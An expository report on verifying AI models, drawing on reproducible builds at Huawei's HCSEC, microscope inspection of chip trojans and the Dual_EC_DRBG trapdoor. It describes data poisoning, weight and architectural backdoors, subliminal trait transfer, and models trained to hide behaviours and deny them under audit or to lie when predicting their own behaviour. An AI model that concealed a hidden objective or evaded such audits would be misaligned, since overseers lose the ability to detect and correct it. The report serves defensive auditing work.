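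Even with full access, HCSEC could not trace the executables in British networks back to the code it had examined. In a pilot covering four products, Huawei and HCSEC could build only one repeatably by the time of the 2018 report. The HCSEC Oversight Board said that year that it could offer only limited assurance until such tracing was possible.

A year later, no British operator had been able to install even the repeatable version, because it depended on software versions that the operators' networks did not have. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) described build machines with many remnants of earlier builds, outdated tools that did not always give the same result, and components with the same version number but significantly different contents. The board again gave only limited assurance, this time mainly because of broader defects in Huawei's engineering.

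The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. But a process this disorderly could also hide a deliberate change, because most builds already differ for no clear reason.

By 2020 the centre had verified eight builds. It accepted differences that Huawei could easily explain, whereas Debian requires an exact match. Huawei still treated the task as a special project for Britain, so the NCSC doubted that the effort would last. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* records Huawei's commitment to provide matching builds for all official releases of carrier products sold in Britain from December 2020. It also reports no overall improvement in software quality that year, which supports the board's 2019 warning that linking source code to an executable does not assure quality or security.

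An AI auditor who receives a developer's training code could easily be in the same position as HCSEC in 2011. The code may be genuine but leave out some of what the developer ran. The auditor should ask early for a demonstration that the code produces the model, or at least a small model that the developer trained in the same way.

### Are the audited weights the deployed weights?

For AI models, the easiest step to check is the last one, whether a model's weights are the ones the auditor examined. The auditor can compute a hash of the examined weights, which changes if anyone alters even one weight. The developer can sign the hash with a secret key to confirm which files it vouches for. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool that records the hashes of a model's files and signs the record. Anyone who downloads the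 files can check them against the signature.

Customers who only send prompts to the developer's servers never receive the weights. The server can instead offer them attestation, in which its processor measures what the operator has loaded into a protected part of the machine and signs the result with a key meant never to leave the chip. The customer then compares this result with the value in the audit report.

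Attestation depends on trusting the chip maker and keeping the key secret. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the developer or its cloud provider has but a remote intruder does not. Attestation is therefore weakest against the party that the auditor may most need to check.

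The auditor also has to decide which files the signed list should cover. Developers often run a compressed version of a model that stores each weight with fewer digits, and this version has a different hash from the original. The auditor can test the compressed version or repeat the compression and compare the results. The list should also include the hidden instructions and filters around the model, because they affect its behaviour. If only the auditor can request attestation, the developer could connect the auditor to one server and customers to another.

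These are problems of engineering and access, and the methods for solving them already exist. Developers can provide signed weights and attested servers if an auditor asks for them.

### Did the weights come from the declared data and code?

Training resembles compilation in that it turns data, code and random numbers into weights. The equivalent of a reproducible build would be for the auditor to retrain the model and compare hashes of the weights. This is difficult because training runs rarely produce identical weights, even without tampering, and each run is very expensive.

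Training runs differ partly because computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 after adding the 1 gives 0, while subtracting it first gives 1. The chips that train models split long sums into many pieces, and the order in which they add the pieces can vary between runs or types of chip. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous step, so tiny differences can grow over thousands of steps.

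Developers can fix the order of the sums, though this usually slows the computation, but another type of chip may still give different results. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) dealt with this by calculating more precisely than necessary, rounding the results and recording how the trainer rounded borderline cases. An auditor could then reproduce the training of two fairly small networks exactly on other types of Nvidia chip.

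*Verde* (Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of operations that give identical results on different hardware, along with a way to settle disputes. Two or more parties train the same model and record hashes of their intermediate results. If their final results differ, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and repeats only that one, which takes very little work. The method works if at least one trainer is honest, but at least two parties must train the model in full.

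Almost no auditor could repeat a frontier model's training run. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Repeating a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the Illinois law, would take 20,000 chips almost five months and cost about $140 million.

### Repeating only part of the run

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a cheaper approach in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They call it proof of training data: a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights. In outline, a scheme of this kind works as follows:

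1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model.
2. The developer gives the verifier hashes of the checkpoints, the code and the training data in the order of use, so that it cannot change them later without detection.
3. The verifier chooses some segments of the run at random.
4. The verifier starts from the checkpoint before each chosen segment, trains on the listed data and checks that the result is close enough to the next checkpoint.

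If a run has 1,000 segments, repeating 10 of them takes about 1% of the original computation. If the developer used undeclared data in 100 of the segments, the verifier has about a 65% chance of picking at least one of them. Repeating 100 segments makes this almost certain. But if the developer tampered with just one segment, the chance of picking it is 1% with 10 repeats and 10% with 100. Sampling is therefore much more likely to expose a large undeclared dataset than a single small change.

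A backdoor may need only a small change to the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. That many documents would easily fit in one segment of a frontier run. Later training might weaken the backdoor, so an attacker would probably choose a segment near the end. The verifier should therefore always repeat the last segments and confirm that the final checkpoint has the same hash as the deployed weights.

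A second test in the 2023 proposal takes much less compute per segment because it requires no training. Models tend to do slightly better on examples they have just trained on than on similar examples they have not seen. The verifier runs a checkpoint on the data listed for the preceding segment and looks for this effect, which will be missing if the developer listed data it didn't use. The test is poor at detecting a few extra documents that the developer used but didn't list.

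Accepting a "close enough" match in the fourth step is another weakness. Unless the training is deterministic, the verifier has to tolerate some difference between the repeated segment and the checkpoint, and an attacker can try to stay within that margin. Choudhary and colleagues hid a backdoor under random noise in a classifier's weights. Honest repeats vary much less than that, and whether a backdoor could fit inside their variation probably depends on the model and the length of the segments. If the training could be repeated exactly, the verifier would not need a margin.

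The records are bulky and sensitive. A checkpoint from which training can resume typically holds at least three 32-bit numbers for each weight, or 12 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. A thousand such checkpoints would take up 12 petabytes. The verifier also needs the training data, which developers guard closely, and enough of the right chips to repeat the segments.

A developer could use a cryptographic proof to show that it had performed every training step correctly without revealing the data. For now, producing such proofs is too slow to be practical. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports that proving a single training step took about 15 minutes for a network with 10 million weights.

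### Models that help to train other models

The later stages of training add an obstacle that does not arise in compiling software. A model may write thousands of answers to a problem, which other programs or models score, and training then reinforces the best ones. To repeat a segment of this training, the verifier needs every answer and score, and evidence that the declared grader gave those scores.

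Developers also train models on text that older models have written, which creates a fairly close parallel to Thompson's attack. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the preference and trained a second model on the rest. The second model acquired the preference too. An auditor who read the numbers would have found nothing suspicious, just as a reader of Thompson's source code would have seen an ordinary compiler.

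The effect generally appeared only when both models came from the same base model or closely matched ones. A developer worried about inheriting a hidden trait could therefore generate the training text with an unrelated model, much as Wheeler uses a second compiler. Unlike Wheeler, the developer could not then check the two results by comparing them bit for bit, because the two texts would produce different models even if both were clean. Provenance records should in any case list every model that wrote or graded training material, along with its origin.

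### What a perfect record would leave open

If a developer solved all these problems, an auditor could generate the random numbers jointly with the developer, repeat every segment exactly, and check the final hash against the deployed weights. If they matched, the auditor could conclude that nobody had edited the weights or rigged the random numbers. This would rule out the known ways of planting a cryptographically protected backdoor, provided that the training code was not malicious and no attacker had used a secret key to craft the training inputs.

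Repeating the training would not rule out poisoned data. If the declared list included poisoned documents, the auditor would train on them too, and the resulting model would match the product exactly. Finding them would mean examining the data, which contains trillions of words, too many for people to read.

A perfect record would also do little to rule out a hidden objective that arose in training. A reviewer who has read a program's source code knows a good deal about what a matching executable will do, but training data and code do not describe the finished model's behavior in this way. If an honest run produced a model with a hidden objective, an exact repeat would produce the same model.

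The records would be more useful once someone had noticed odd behaviour. An investigator could test the saved checkpoints to find when the behaviour first appeared, then check what the model was training on at the time. Thompson's victims had no such records, and because they had noticed nothing odd, they had no reason to look for any.

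## Inspecting the finished product

A buyer who doubts a foundry's records can have a laboratory take a chip apart, photograph its circuits with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the layout file that the designer sent to the foundry. If they match, the buyer has evidence of what the foundry made that doesn't depend on the foundry's records.

### From chip to picture

A chip's transistors lie in its lowest layer, grouped into standard cells, beneath many layers of wiring. The laboratory therefore mills and etches away the silicon from the underside until the cells are visible, then takes several thousand images with a scanning electron microscope. Software stitches the images together, flips the result because the layout shows the chip from above, and corrects small distortions until every cell in the layout lines up with its image.

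The layout gives the type of cell at each position, so an analyst can tell what should appear there. Some positions should contain only filler cells, which have no logic. Logic cells contain vias, small metal connections between layers that show up as bright dots, so dots in a filler's position suggest that someone has added a circuit. To find swapped cells, the software compares each cell with another of the same type on the same chip. This works because a design may use one type of cell thousands of times, and an attacker would probably swap only a few.

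*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. Because the chips already existed, a red team altered the layout files instead, which creates the same kind of mismatch. It made ten changes per chip at random positions, four that imitated an added cell and six that imitated a replaced one. A blue team that did not know where to look found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 additions. The three it missed were replacements on the 28 nm chip.

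The software also raised 517 false alarms, 360 of them on the 28 nm chip. Dust and debris caused 161 of the 517. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* gives the number of standard cells examined as over 1.5 million, while the researchers' slides give 3.4 million cells, presumably because that figure includes fillers. Even on the smaller count, only about one cell in 3,000 raised a false alarm. A person has to check each alarm, which is tedious but feasible.

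Imaging an area of only one or two square millimetres took between 23 and 53 hours per chip. At the rate for the 28 nm chip, one microscope would take about five months to image 100 square millimetres.

### What a few destroyed chips say about the rest

Preparing a chip for this inspection destroys it, so nobody can install a chip that has passed. According to Dorschel and colleagues, the gentler methods have limits of their own. Sufficiently detailed X-ray imaging has so far required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, and infrared images are too coarse. A laboratory therefore inspects a few chips and draws conclusions about the others.

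Suppose that someone has altered a fraction p of a large batch, and the laboratory destroys n chips chosen at random. If it recognises every altered chip it examines, the chance that it misses all of them is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

The table gives this chance for three sample sizes, and the sample needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one altered chip.

| Share of chips altered | Missed with 1 inspected | Missed with 10 inspected | Missed with 100 inspected | Sample for a 95% chance |
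|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 2,995 |

The share depends on where the attacker worked. Someone who alters the layout file before the foundry makes its masks changes every chip that those masks produce, so inspecting one chip may be enough. Someone who slips a few altered chips into a delivery can keep the share very low. Imaging 299 chips at 36 hours each would take one microscope about 15 months. If three chips in an order of 3,000 were bad, the laboratory would have to destroy about 1,900 to have a 95% chance of finding one. (That is fewer than in the table because the order is small enough for each destroyed chip to shrink the remaining pool noticeably.)

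The buyer also has to choose the sample, since a dishonest foundry could hand over only clean chips. A larger sample helps only if the alteration can be seen. If a fraction p of the chips are altered and the laboratory recognises each altered chip with independent probability d, the chance of finding none in a sample of n chips is (1 − dp)<sup>n</sup>. Dust may hide the alteration on one chip but not on another, so examining more chips can help. But if the altered cell looks exactly like the original, d is zero, and the laboratory could destroy the whole batch during inspection without finding anything.

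### Cells that look the same

The three misses at 28 nm had at least two possible explanations. The images might have been too poor, which a better microscope would fix, or the cells themselves might look too similar. In March 2026, Dorschel and colleagues used the published images to distinguish between these explanations.

For each type of cell, the researchers lined up 50 copies and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed nearly all the noise. They then compared every pair of cell types with the same width but different logic, and scored each pair by the share of vias that line up. Cells with identical patterns score 1, and two cells with 16 vias between them, 12 of which match, score 0.75.

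Five pairs scored 1 at 28 nm, compared with one each at 90 nm and 40 nm. None did at 65 nm, where the closest pair scored 0.97. The average score was also highest at 28 nm, at 0.50 against 0.35 to 0.37 for the other processes. Since these pairs still looked alike without the noise, the researchers concluded that the problem lies largely in the cell library, the foundry's catalogue of standard cells. They expect it to get worse in smaller processes, which is plausible, but they had only one library for each process.

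Most of the look-alike cells are logical opposites. For example, a buffer passes on the bit it receives and an inverter flips it, so swapping one for the other can reverse a decision without any change to the wiring. The privilege backdoor in the Ibex processor took two swaps at 28 nm and three at 65 nm. It had no trigger, so any program that tried to read protected memory would have exposed it. A version that stayed dormant until triggered would need considerably more swaps. The researchers made these changes only in design files and did not manufacture the chips.

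They also turned their similarity score into a detector and ran it on the replaced cells from 2023. The table includes false alarms for replaced cells only.

| Process | Identical-looking pairs | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 1 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 1 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
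| 28 nm | 5 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

Bright specks that looked like vias caused the many false alarms in the 65 nm images. The older method does better on such images, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods.

The researchers' detector found all 24 replaced cells, but the red team had chosen its replacements at random. An attacker who knew the library would choose replacements that look identical to the original cells. When the researchers simulated swaps within the five pairs of identical-looking cells at 28 nm, the detector missed a large share of the swaps.

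Their remedy is to keep such cells out of the design. At 28 nm, this meant barring nine cell types, which increased the test processor's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker can still insert a barred cell from the foundry's library, but it will stand out in the images because no legitimate cell in the design looks like it. The analysis takes about a day of computing on a laptop and a few hours of manual checking, and designers need to do it only once for each library. Because this is so little effort, buyers of high-security chips should ask for it, and they have to ask before production because an inspector cannot add this protection to a finished chip.

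### Trojans smaller than a swapped cell

Dorschel and colleagues considered only attackers who exchange one library cell for another, but a malicious foundry could do more. In 2013 Becker and colleagues proposed trojans that leave every cell and wire in place and change only the dopants, the traces of other elements that determine how a transistor conducts. In *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level*, Schneier (2018) quotes their claim that such trojans resist detection by "fine-grain optical inspection" and by comparison with clean chips. One of the two designs Becker's team altered came from the random number generator in Intel's processors, which programs use to make secret keys.

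About a year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) contradicted the claim that dopant-level trojans are undetectable. The team made a test chip with the same kind of hidden differences and could tell all the dopant types apart with an electron microscope. The inspector has to photograph a different layer, which can take up to 16 times as many images as a layer of metal wiring. Dopant-level trojans therefore seem to be detectable in principle, and the practical obstacle is the amount of imaging required. Dorschel and colleagues still consider it difficult to get such images at a consistent quality across a whole chip.

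In 2016, researchers built a trojan called A2 into a working processor. It can consist of a single added cell that acts only after a long run of rare events. It worked in all ten chips the researchers tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and none of five ordinary benchmark programs set it off. It also uses far too little power to show up in electrical measurements. But the intended layout has filler or empty space where the extra cell sits, so a picture of the chip should reveal it, and Puschner and colleagues found every added cell in their test. Dopant changes are harder to see, but they can't easily produce such an elaborate trigger, which makes them easier to find by running the chip. An attacker therefore has to trade one kind of concealment against the other, and a laboratory that both photographs and tests chips is much harder to fool.

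Designers can also try to leave no room for additions. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest using layouts of six cryptographic circuits for a 7 nm process. Four teams with 23 designers in total spent an estimated 3,240 hours packing the layouts more tightly, while three attackers tried to insert 36 different trojans. The defences made insertion considerably harder. Most attempts failed or produced layouts with manufacturing-rule violations, which a foundry's routine checks might catch. But the attackers' most aggressive method got every trojan into every layout, in a few cases without any such violation. Tight packing is therefore no substitute for inspection. The contest used only layout files, so it did not test how well inspection would work at 7 nm.

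### The golden-reference problem

All these comparisons need a trusted baseline. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes physical inspection without one as subjective and error-prone. The obvious golden reference is a clean chip, but Knechtel and colleagues point out that a buyer who distrusts the foundry has no good reason to trust any particular chip from it.

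Puschner and colleagues avoid this problem by using the layout file as their reference and assuming that the design is clean. If a dishonest designer has put a trojan in the layout, the chip will still match it, just as a reproducible build matches malicious source code. Buyers of commercial chips usually don't have the layout file.

### A perfect picture of the weights

An AI auditor with white-box access avoids most of the practical difficulties of inspecting a chip. Copying a file of weights does not damage it, and every copy with the same hash contains the same numbers, so findings from one copy apply to all of them. Several teams can examine the weights at once, or return to them years later with better tools. The auditor can also read each weight exactly, whereas a chip laboratory works for days to get an imperfect image, with dust and blur. However, it is difficult to know what the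 weights should look like.

The auditor does have a reference for one part of a model, its architecture. Engineers design the model's operations and the connections between them, so they can write this structure down for others to check. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys attacks that add a hidden branch to it. In one experiment the survey describes, such a backdoor still worked 96% of the time after researchers reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean data, compared with less than 2% for an ordinary backdoor in the weights.

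In a user study that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed one of these branches. An auditor should therefore use software to compare the architecture with the documented design. The auditor should also check the version that runs on the developer's servers, because a corrupted compiler can add a branch after the review. That version may not exactly match the reviewed one even without tampering, because compilers also rearrange operations for legitimate reasons.

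The best reference for the weights is usually an earlier version of the same model. If a hospital's supplier has fine-tuned a well-known open model, an auditor can compare the two and see exactly which numbers changed. This narrows the search, but the auditor still doesn't know what the changes do, and the earlier version may have had a backdoor too. A developer that trains a frontier model from scratch has no clean version to offer for comparison.

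### What interpretability tools find

Without a reference, the auditor has to work out what the weights do. Interpretability researchers build tools for this, most of which read activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks these numbers down into features, which researchers give short labels such as a topic or a tone. An activation oracle is a second model trained to answer questions about the first one's activations.

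If such tools could assign a function to every part of a network, an auditor could check the list for anything that didn't belong. A chip analyst can do roughly this because a cell library has only a few hundred types of cell, each with a known function. A network's features have no official catalogue, and their labels are guesses. Two studies from 2026 suggest how far the tools are from producing such a list.

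For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and was further trained not to confess it. An AI investigator then examined each version and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and an attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with its best tool, which needed no access to the model's internals.

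White-box tools helped less. They helped most clearly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. The average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on these models, but stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, and the stronger training against confession often made white-box tools a hindrance.

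These results may somewhat understate how useful the tools are. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the tools sometimes produced accurate evidence that the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, overlooked or misread. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and a more capable one might do better with the same evidence. But every model in the benchmark had something to find. The success rates therefore don't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a clean model, whereas Puschner and colleagues could count their false alarms.

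In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted, which makes their work more relevant to objectives that arise in training. They searched ordinary conversations for odd responses and edited the prompts to find the cause. One model, Gemma 3, misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers gave two misleadingly named parameters neutral names.

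The researchers then asked another AI model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The predictor saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also use one of three interpretability tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, even after an AI agent spent a night trying to make the tools more useful.

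The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour it caused, but rarely the connection between them. One tool produces plain-English descriptions of the activations, and these included an explicit statement of the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read activations but not change them, because changing them comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess. The study suggests that an auditor who reads through a model's features and finds nothing suspicious has learned fairly little. It doesn't show that white-box access is useless, because a real auditor could also change activations freely. Better tools may make reading features more informative for many kinds of hidden behaviour, but not for the backdoors in simple networks that cryptographers have proved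 undetectable under standard assumptions.

### Training a model so that others can inspect it

Chip designers can make inspection easier by avoiding nine types of cell, with almost no drawbacks. The closest equivalent for AI is a plain, published architecture without unnecessary branches, in which any addition would stand out. This would also have few drawbacks, but it would protect only the architecture. To protect the weights in the same way, developers would need to know which learned structures are easy to confuse with harmless ones, and no list of these structures exists.

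Training may be able to make a model's behaviour easier to explain. In the second part of their study, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own answers. The models improved substantially, including on conversations from a source they had not trained on and on a standard test with hints hidden in the prompt. Explanations of behaviour in the models' own words would be more useful to an auditor, but training models to give them had mixed results.

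Self-prediction differs from barring look-alike cells because the auditor has to rely on the model's answers. An inverter cannot change its appearance under a microscope, but a model with a hidden objective might predict its behaviour accurately on harmless questions and lie about the ones that matter. Self-prediction could still be a useful source of leads on behaviour that arose by accident and that the model has no reason to conceal. An auditor can check those leads by editing the prompt and running the model again.

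Training can also make inspection harder. After Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models on the prompts that had made them confess, the models confessed much less often but kept the behaviour. A developer might unintentionally cause something similar by retraining a model until an inspection tool stops raising alarms. The tool would then raise no alarms whether the training had removed the problem or only hidden it. Auditors should therefore ask which tools the developer used during training, and keep some of their own that the developer has never had.

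## Validating a cryptographic module against a published standard

A published standard fixes the correct output of an encryption algorithm for every input. This puts laboratories that test cryptographic products in a much better position than an auditor reading a model's weights, who has no document specifying what they should be. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian partner announced their validation programme, the CMVP, in 1995. They have since validated over 5,000 modules, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a page the agency keeps up to date.

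Vendors take part because the programme is mandatory for federal agencies. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) treats data protected only by unvalidated cryptography as unprotected plain text.

### A module's path through the programme

The vendor first draws a boundary around the module and chooses one of four security levels. The requirements cover 11 areas and become stricter at each level. From level 2 upwards, hardware must resist or respond to physical tampering (808bits, *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it*, 2026). The Go Cryptographic Module, a library for programs written in Go, has a level 1 certificate that marks physical security as not applicable. The laboratory does not examine anything outside the boundary, such as the application that calls the module or the staff who look after the keys.

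An accredited laboratory then works through a list of assertions, statements that must be true of the module. Each assertion has a list of the documents the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must take. For example, if an assertion requires the module to erase its keys on command, the vendor might have to explain how the module does this, and the tester might give the command and look for remaining keys.

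The laboratory also runs known-answer tests on each algorithm, comparing the module's output on chosen inputs with the output the standard requires. In the basic form of the AES cipher, a given key and block of data have exactly one correct encryption, so the module either passes or fails. These tests are good at catching accidental programming errors, but they would miss behaviour that depends on a rare trigger. The module must also test itself whenever it starts up.

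Comparing outputs with known answers cannot test entropy, the physical randomness from which a module makes its keys, because a good source has no predictable output. The vendor instead submits evidence about the source, which the CMVP assesses through a separate process. A software library may also receive keys from outside its boundary, and the Go module's certificate states that it gives "no assurance" about the minimum security of such keys. The rules are still changing, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists new guidance on random number generators from 20 November 2026.

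Finally, the laboratory sends its results to the CMVP. Reviewers from the two governments return comments. After the laboratory answers them, the programme issues a certificate and adds the module to a public database.

### Two constants and a trapdoor

Computers use a pseudorandom generator to stretch a little true randomness into a long series of random-looking numbers. They use some of these numbers as secret keys and send others openly over the internet, for example when a browser sets up a secure connection. Nobody should be able to work out the secret numbers from the public ones.

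NIST standardised four random number generators in June 2006. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, although no document published at the time seems to have disclosed this. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reports that it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. Its output was also biased, as a Norwegian cryptographer had told NIST three months before the standard was published.

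The generator uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation, together with a rule for adding two points. Adding s copies of a point P gives the point sP. A computer can calculate sP quickly even if s has 77 digits, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover s from P and sP.

The standard supplies two fixed points, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. If x(R) is the x-coordinate of a point R and the current state is s<sub>1</sub>, the generator computes

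output: r<sub>1</sub> = x(s<sub>1</sub>Q)

next state: s<sub>2</sub> = x(s<sub>1</sub>P)

Now suppose that someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. They see the output r<sub>1</sub> and use the curve's equation to find the point R = s<sub>1</sub>Q. Multiplying R by d gives

dR = d(s<sub>1</sub>Q) = s<sub>1</sub>(dQ) = s<sub>1</sub>P

The x-coordinate of this point is s<sub>2</sub>, the generator's next state. From there, they can calculate every later number just as the generator does, including the secret keys. (The equation also allows the mirror image of R, but it leads to the same x-coordinate.)

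The real generator drops the first 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try 65,536 possibilities. About half of them correspond to points on the curve, and a little more output shows which of those is right. In Shumow and Ferguson's experiments with a Q they had made themselves, 32 bytes of output were always enough (*On the Possibility of a Back Door*, 2007).

Some d exists for every possible Q, so security depends on whether anyone knows it. A designer who picks Q at random can't feasibly find d, but one who picks a secret number and calculates Q from it knows d. Both methods produce any given point on the curve with equal probability, so Q doesn't reveal how the designer chose it. The trapdoor is therefore statistically undetectable, because the total variation distance between the two distributions of Q is zero.

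### Warnings and disclosures

In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied by email that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. Anyone with that private key can calculate d. He added that Q could be generated another way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and forbidden him to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not understood why this mattered.

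Two employees of Certicom, a cryptography company, had found the attack by January 2005, and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to a US standards committee that year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted existing devices that used them to be eligible for validation. NIST kept the points and added an appendix on how to generate others, but recommended against doing so.

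In the 2006 version, users could mix extra input into the state, which often stopped the trapdoor from working. A revision in March 2007 added a step that made the trapdoor work again. Officially, the step protected earlier outputs if someone stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have done this better.

Dan Shumow and Ferguson described the attack publicly at a conference in August 2007. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door and did not know whether the designer had the secret number d. That November, Schneier (2007) advised readers in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST wrote to Schneier that it had "no evidence" that anyone had the secret numbers, and left the generator in the standard.

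On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST then strongly recommended against using the generator, and CERT/CC, which publishes warnings about software flaws, passed on the notice. The security company RSA gave developers the same advice on 19 September (Green, 2013, *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG*). NIST eventually removed the generator from the standard, leaving three others.

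By then, NIST's validation list included dozens of commercial software libraries that contained the generator. It was the default in BSAFE, a widely used library from RSA. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that set this default.

Nobody has published d, so outsiders cannot demonstrate the original trapdoor. In 2014 Bernstein and colleagues instead replaced the points in several libraries with points whose d they knew, then attacked secure web connections using a cluster of 16 processors. The C version of BSAFE took at most about two and a half seconds to break, and the Java version took about an hour. Microsoft's library took one to three hours, depending on how many connections the attacker had observed. These results showed that anyone who knew d could practically exploit the trapdoor in real products.

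### Why the tests could not help

A known-answer test of Dual_EC_DRBG gives the generator a starting state and compares its output with numbers calculated from the standard's P and Q. A correct implementation passes whether or not someone knows d, because d appears nowhere in the product. Reading the source code wouldn't reveal whether someone knows d either, because a reviewer would find that the programmer had followed the standard, with no unexplained branch or secret comparison.

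A vendor could have removed the trapdoor by generating a new point Q, but its product would then have lost its certificate. The rules allowed validation only for products that used the published points, and the official tests covered no others. CERT/CC suggested generating new curves as one way to be safe, but noted that this was incompatible with the federal standard.

Conformance testing therefore lets through whatever is hidden in the standard, because the laboratory uses the standard as its golden reference. In this case, the NSA had apparently tampered with that reference. A strict laboratory protects buyers no better than a lax one here. If anything, strict testing helps the saboteur by encouraging every vendor to copy the trapdoor correctly.

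### Validated code that could not run

At least one vendor did not copy it correctly, and the tests missed that too. In December 2013 the OpenSSL project, which publishes a widely used free cryptographic library, announced a fatal bug in its validated module. Stephen Checkoway and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University had found that the module's Dual_EC_DRBG code did not work at all in normal use. The module had nevertheless passed the official algorithm tests several hundred times, across its original and later validations.

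The cause was a self-test that required the generator to compare each block of output with the previous one and stop if they matched, which would suggest that it was stuck. The first block was only used for comparison, so the program discarded it, but failed to move on to the next state. With the extra input that OpenSSL normally supplied, the generator then produced the same block again and the self-test shut it down.

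The laboratory never saw this because it tested a special mode that no customer used. If the program threw away the first block, its output would not match the known answers, so OpenSSL had to provide a mode that kept that block. The program gave correct results when tested in that mode.

OpenSSL's account also confirms the rule about the points. Its developers asked the laboratory whether they had to use the compromised points, and the laboratory told them to do so. They had doubts about the generator but included it because a sponsor had asked for the whole standard, and because validations were so slow and expensive that they put as much as possible into each one. The bug showed that nobody had been using the generator in OpenSSL, unless they had fixed the bug without reporting it.

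Code written for testing has also caused vulnerabilities. A 2007 flaw in an earlier OpenSSL module came from changes that made its random number generator predictable enough to test. Leichter (2007) argued in *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module* that every new mode of operation may bring a new way to fail. 808bits mentions a validated YubiKey whose required self-tests made it weaker than the ordinary consumer model.

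### Constants with a verifiable origin

Standards bodies can prevent designers from choosing the point Q freely, as the designers of Dual_EC_DRBG could. They can publish a phrase, compute its hash, and turn the hash into Q by a fixed procedure that anyone can repeat. The designers would then not know d, the secret number relating Q to the standard's other point, P, because finding it would mean solving the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the alternative that Johnson mentioned in 2004 would have had much the same effect.

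Shumow and Ferguson suggested two other repairs. Each copy of the generator could make its own random Q. Alternatively, the generator could drop about half the bits of each output instead of 16, leaving an attacker far too many possibilities to try.

A verifiable origin rules out this trapdoor but not every hidden weakness. A designer who secretly knows how to break one constant in a million could try a few million phrases and publish one that gives a weak constant, and readers would see nothing odd. The standards body can make this harder by letting several parties contribute to the phrase after the rest of the design is final. The main defence against weaknesses in an algorithm's structure is for outside experts to spend years trying to break it.

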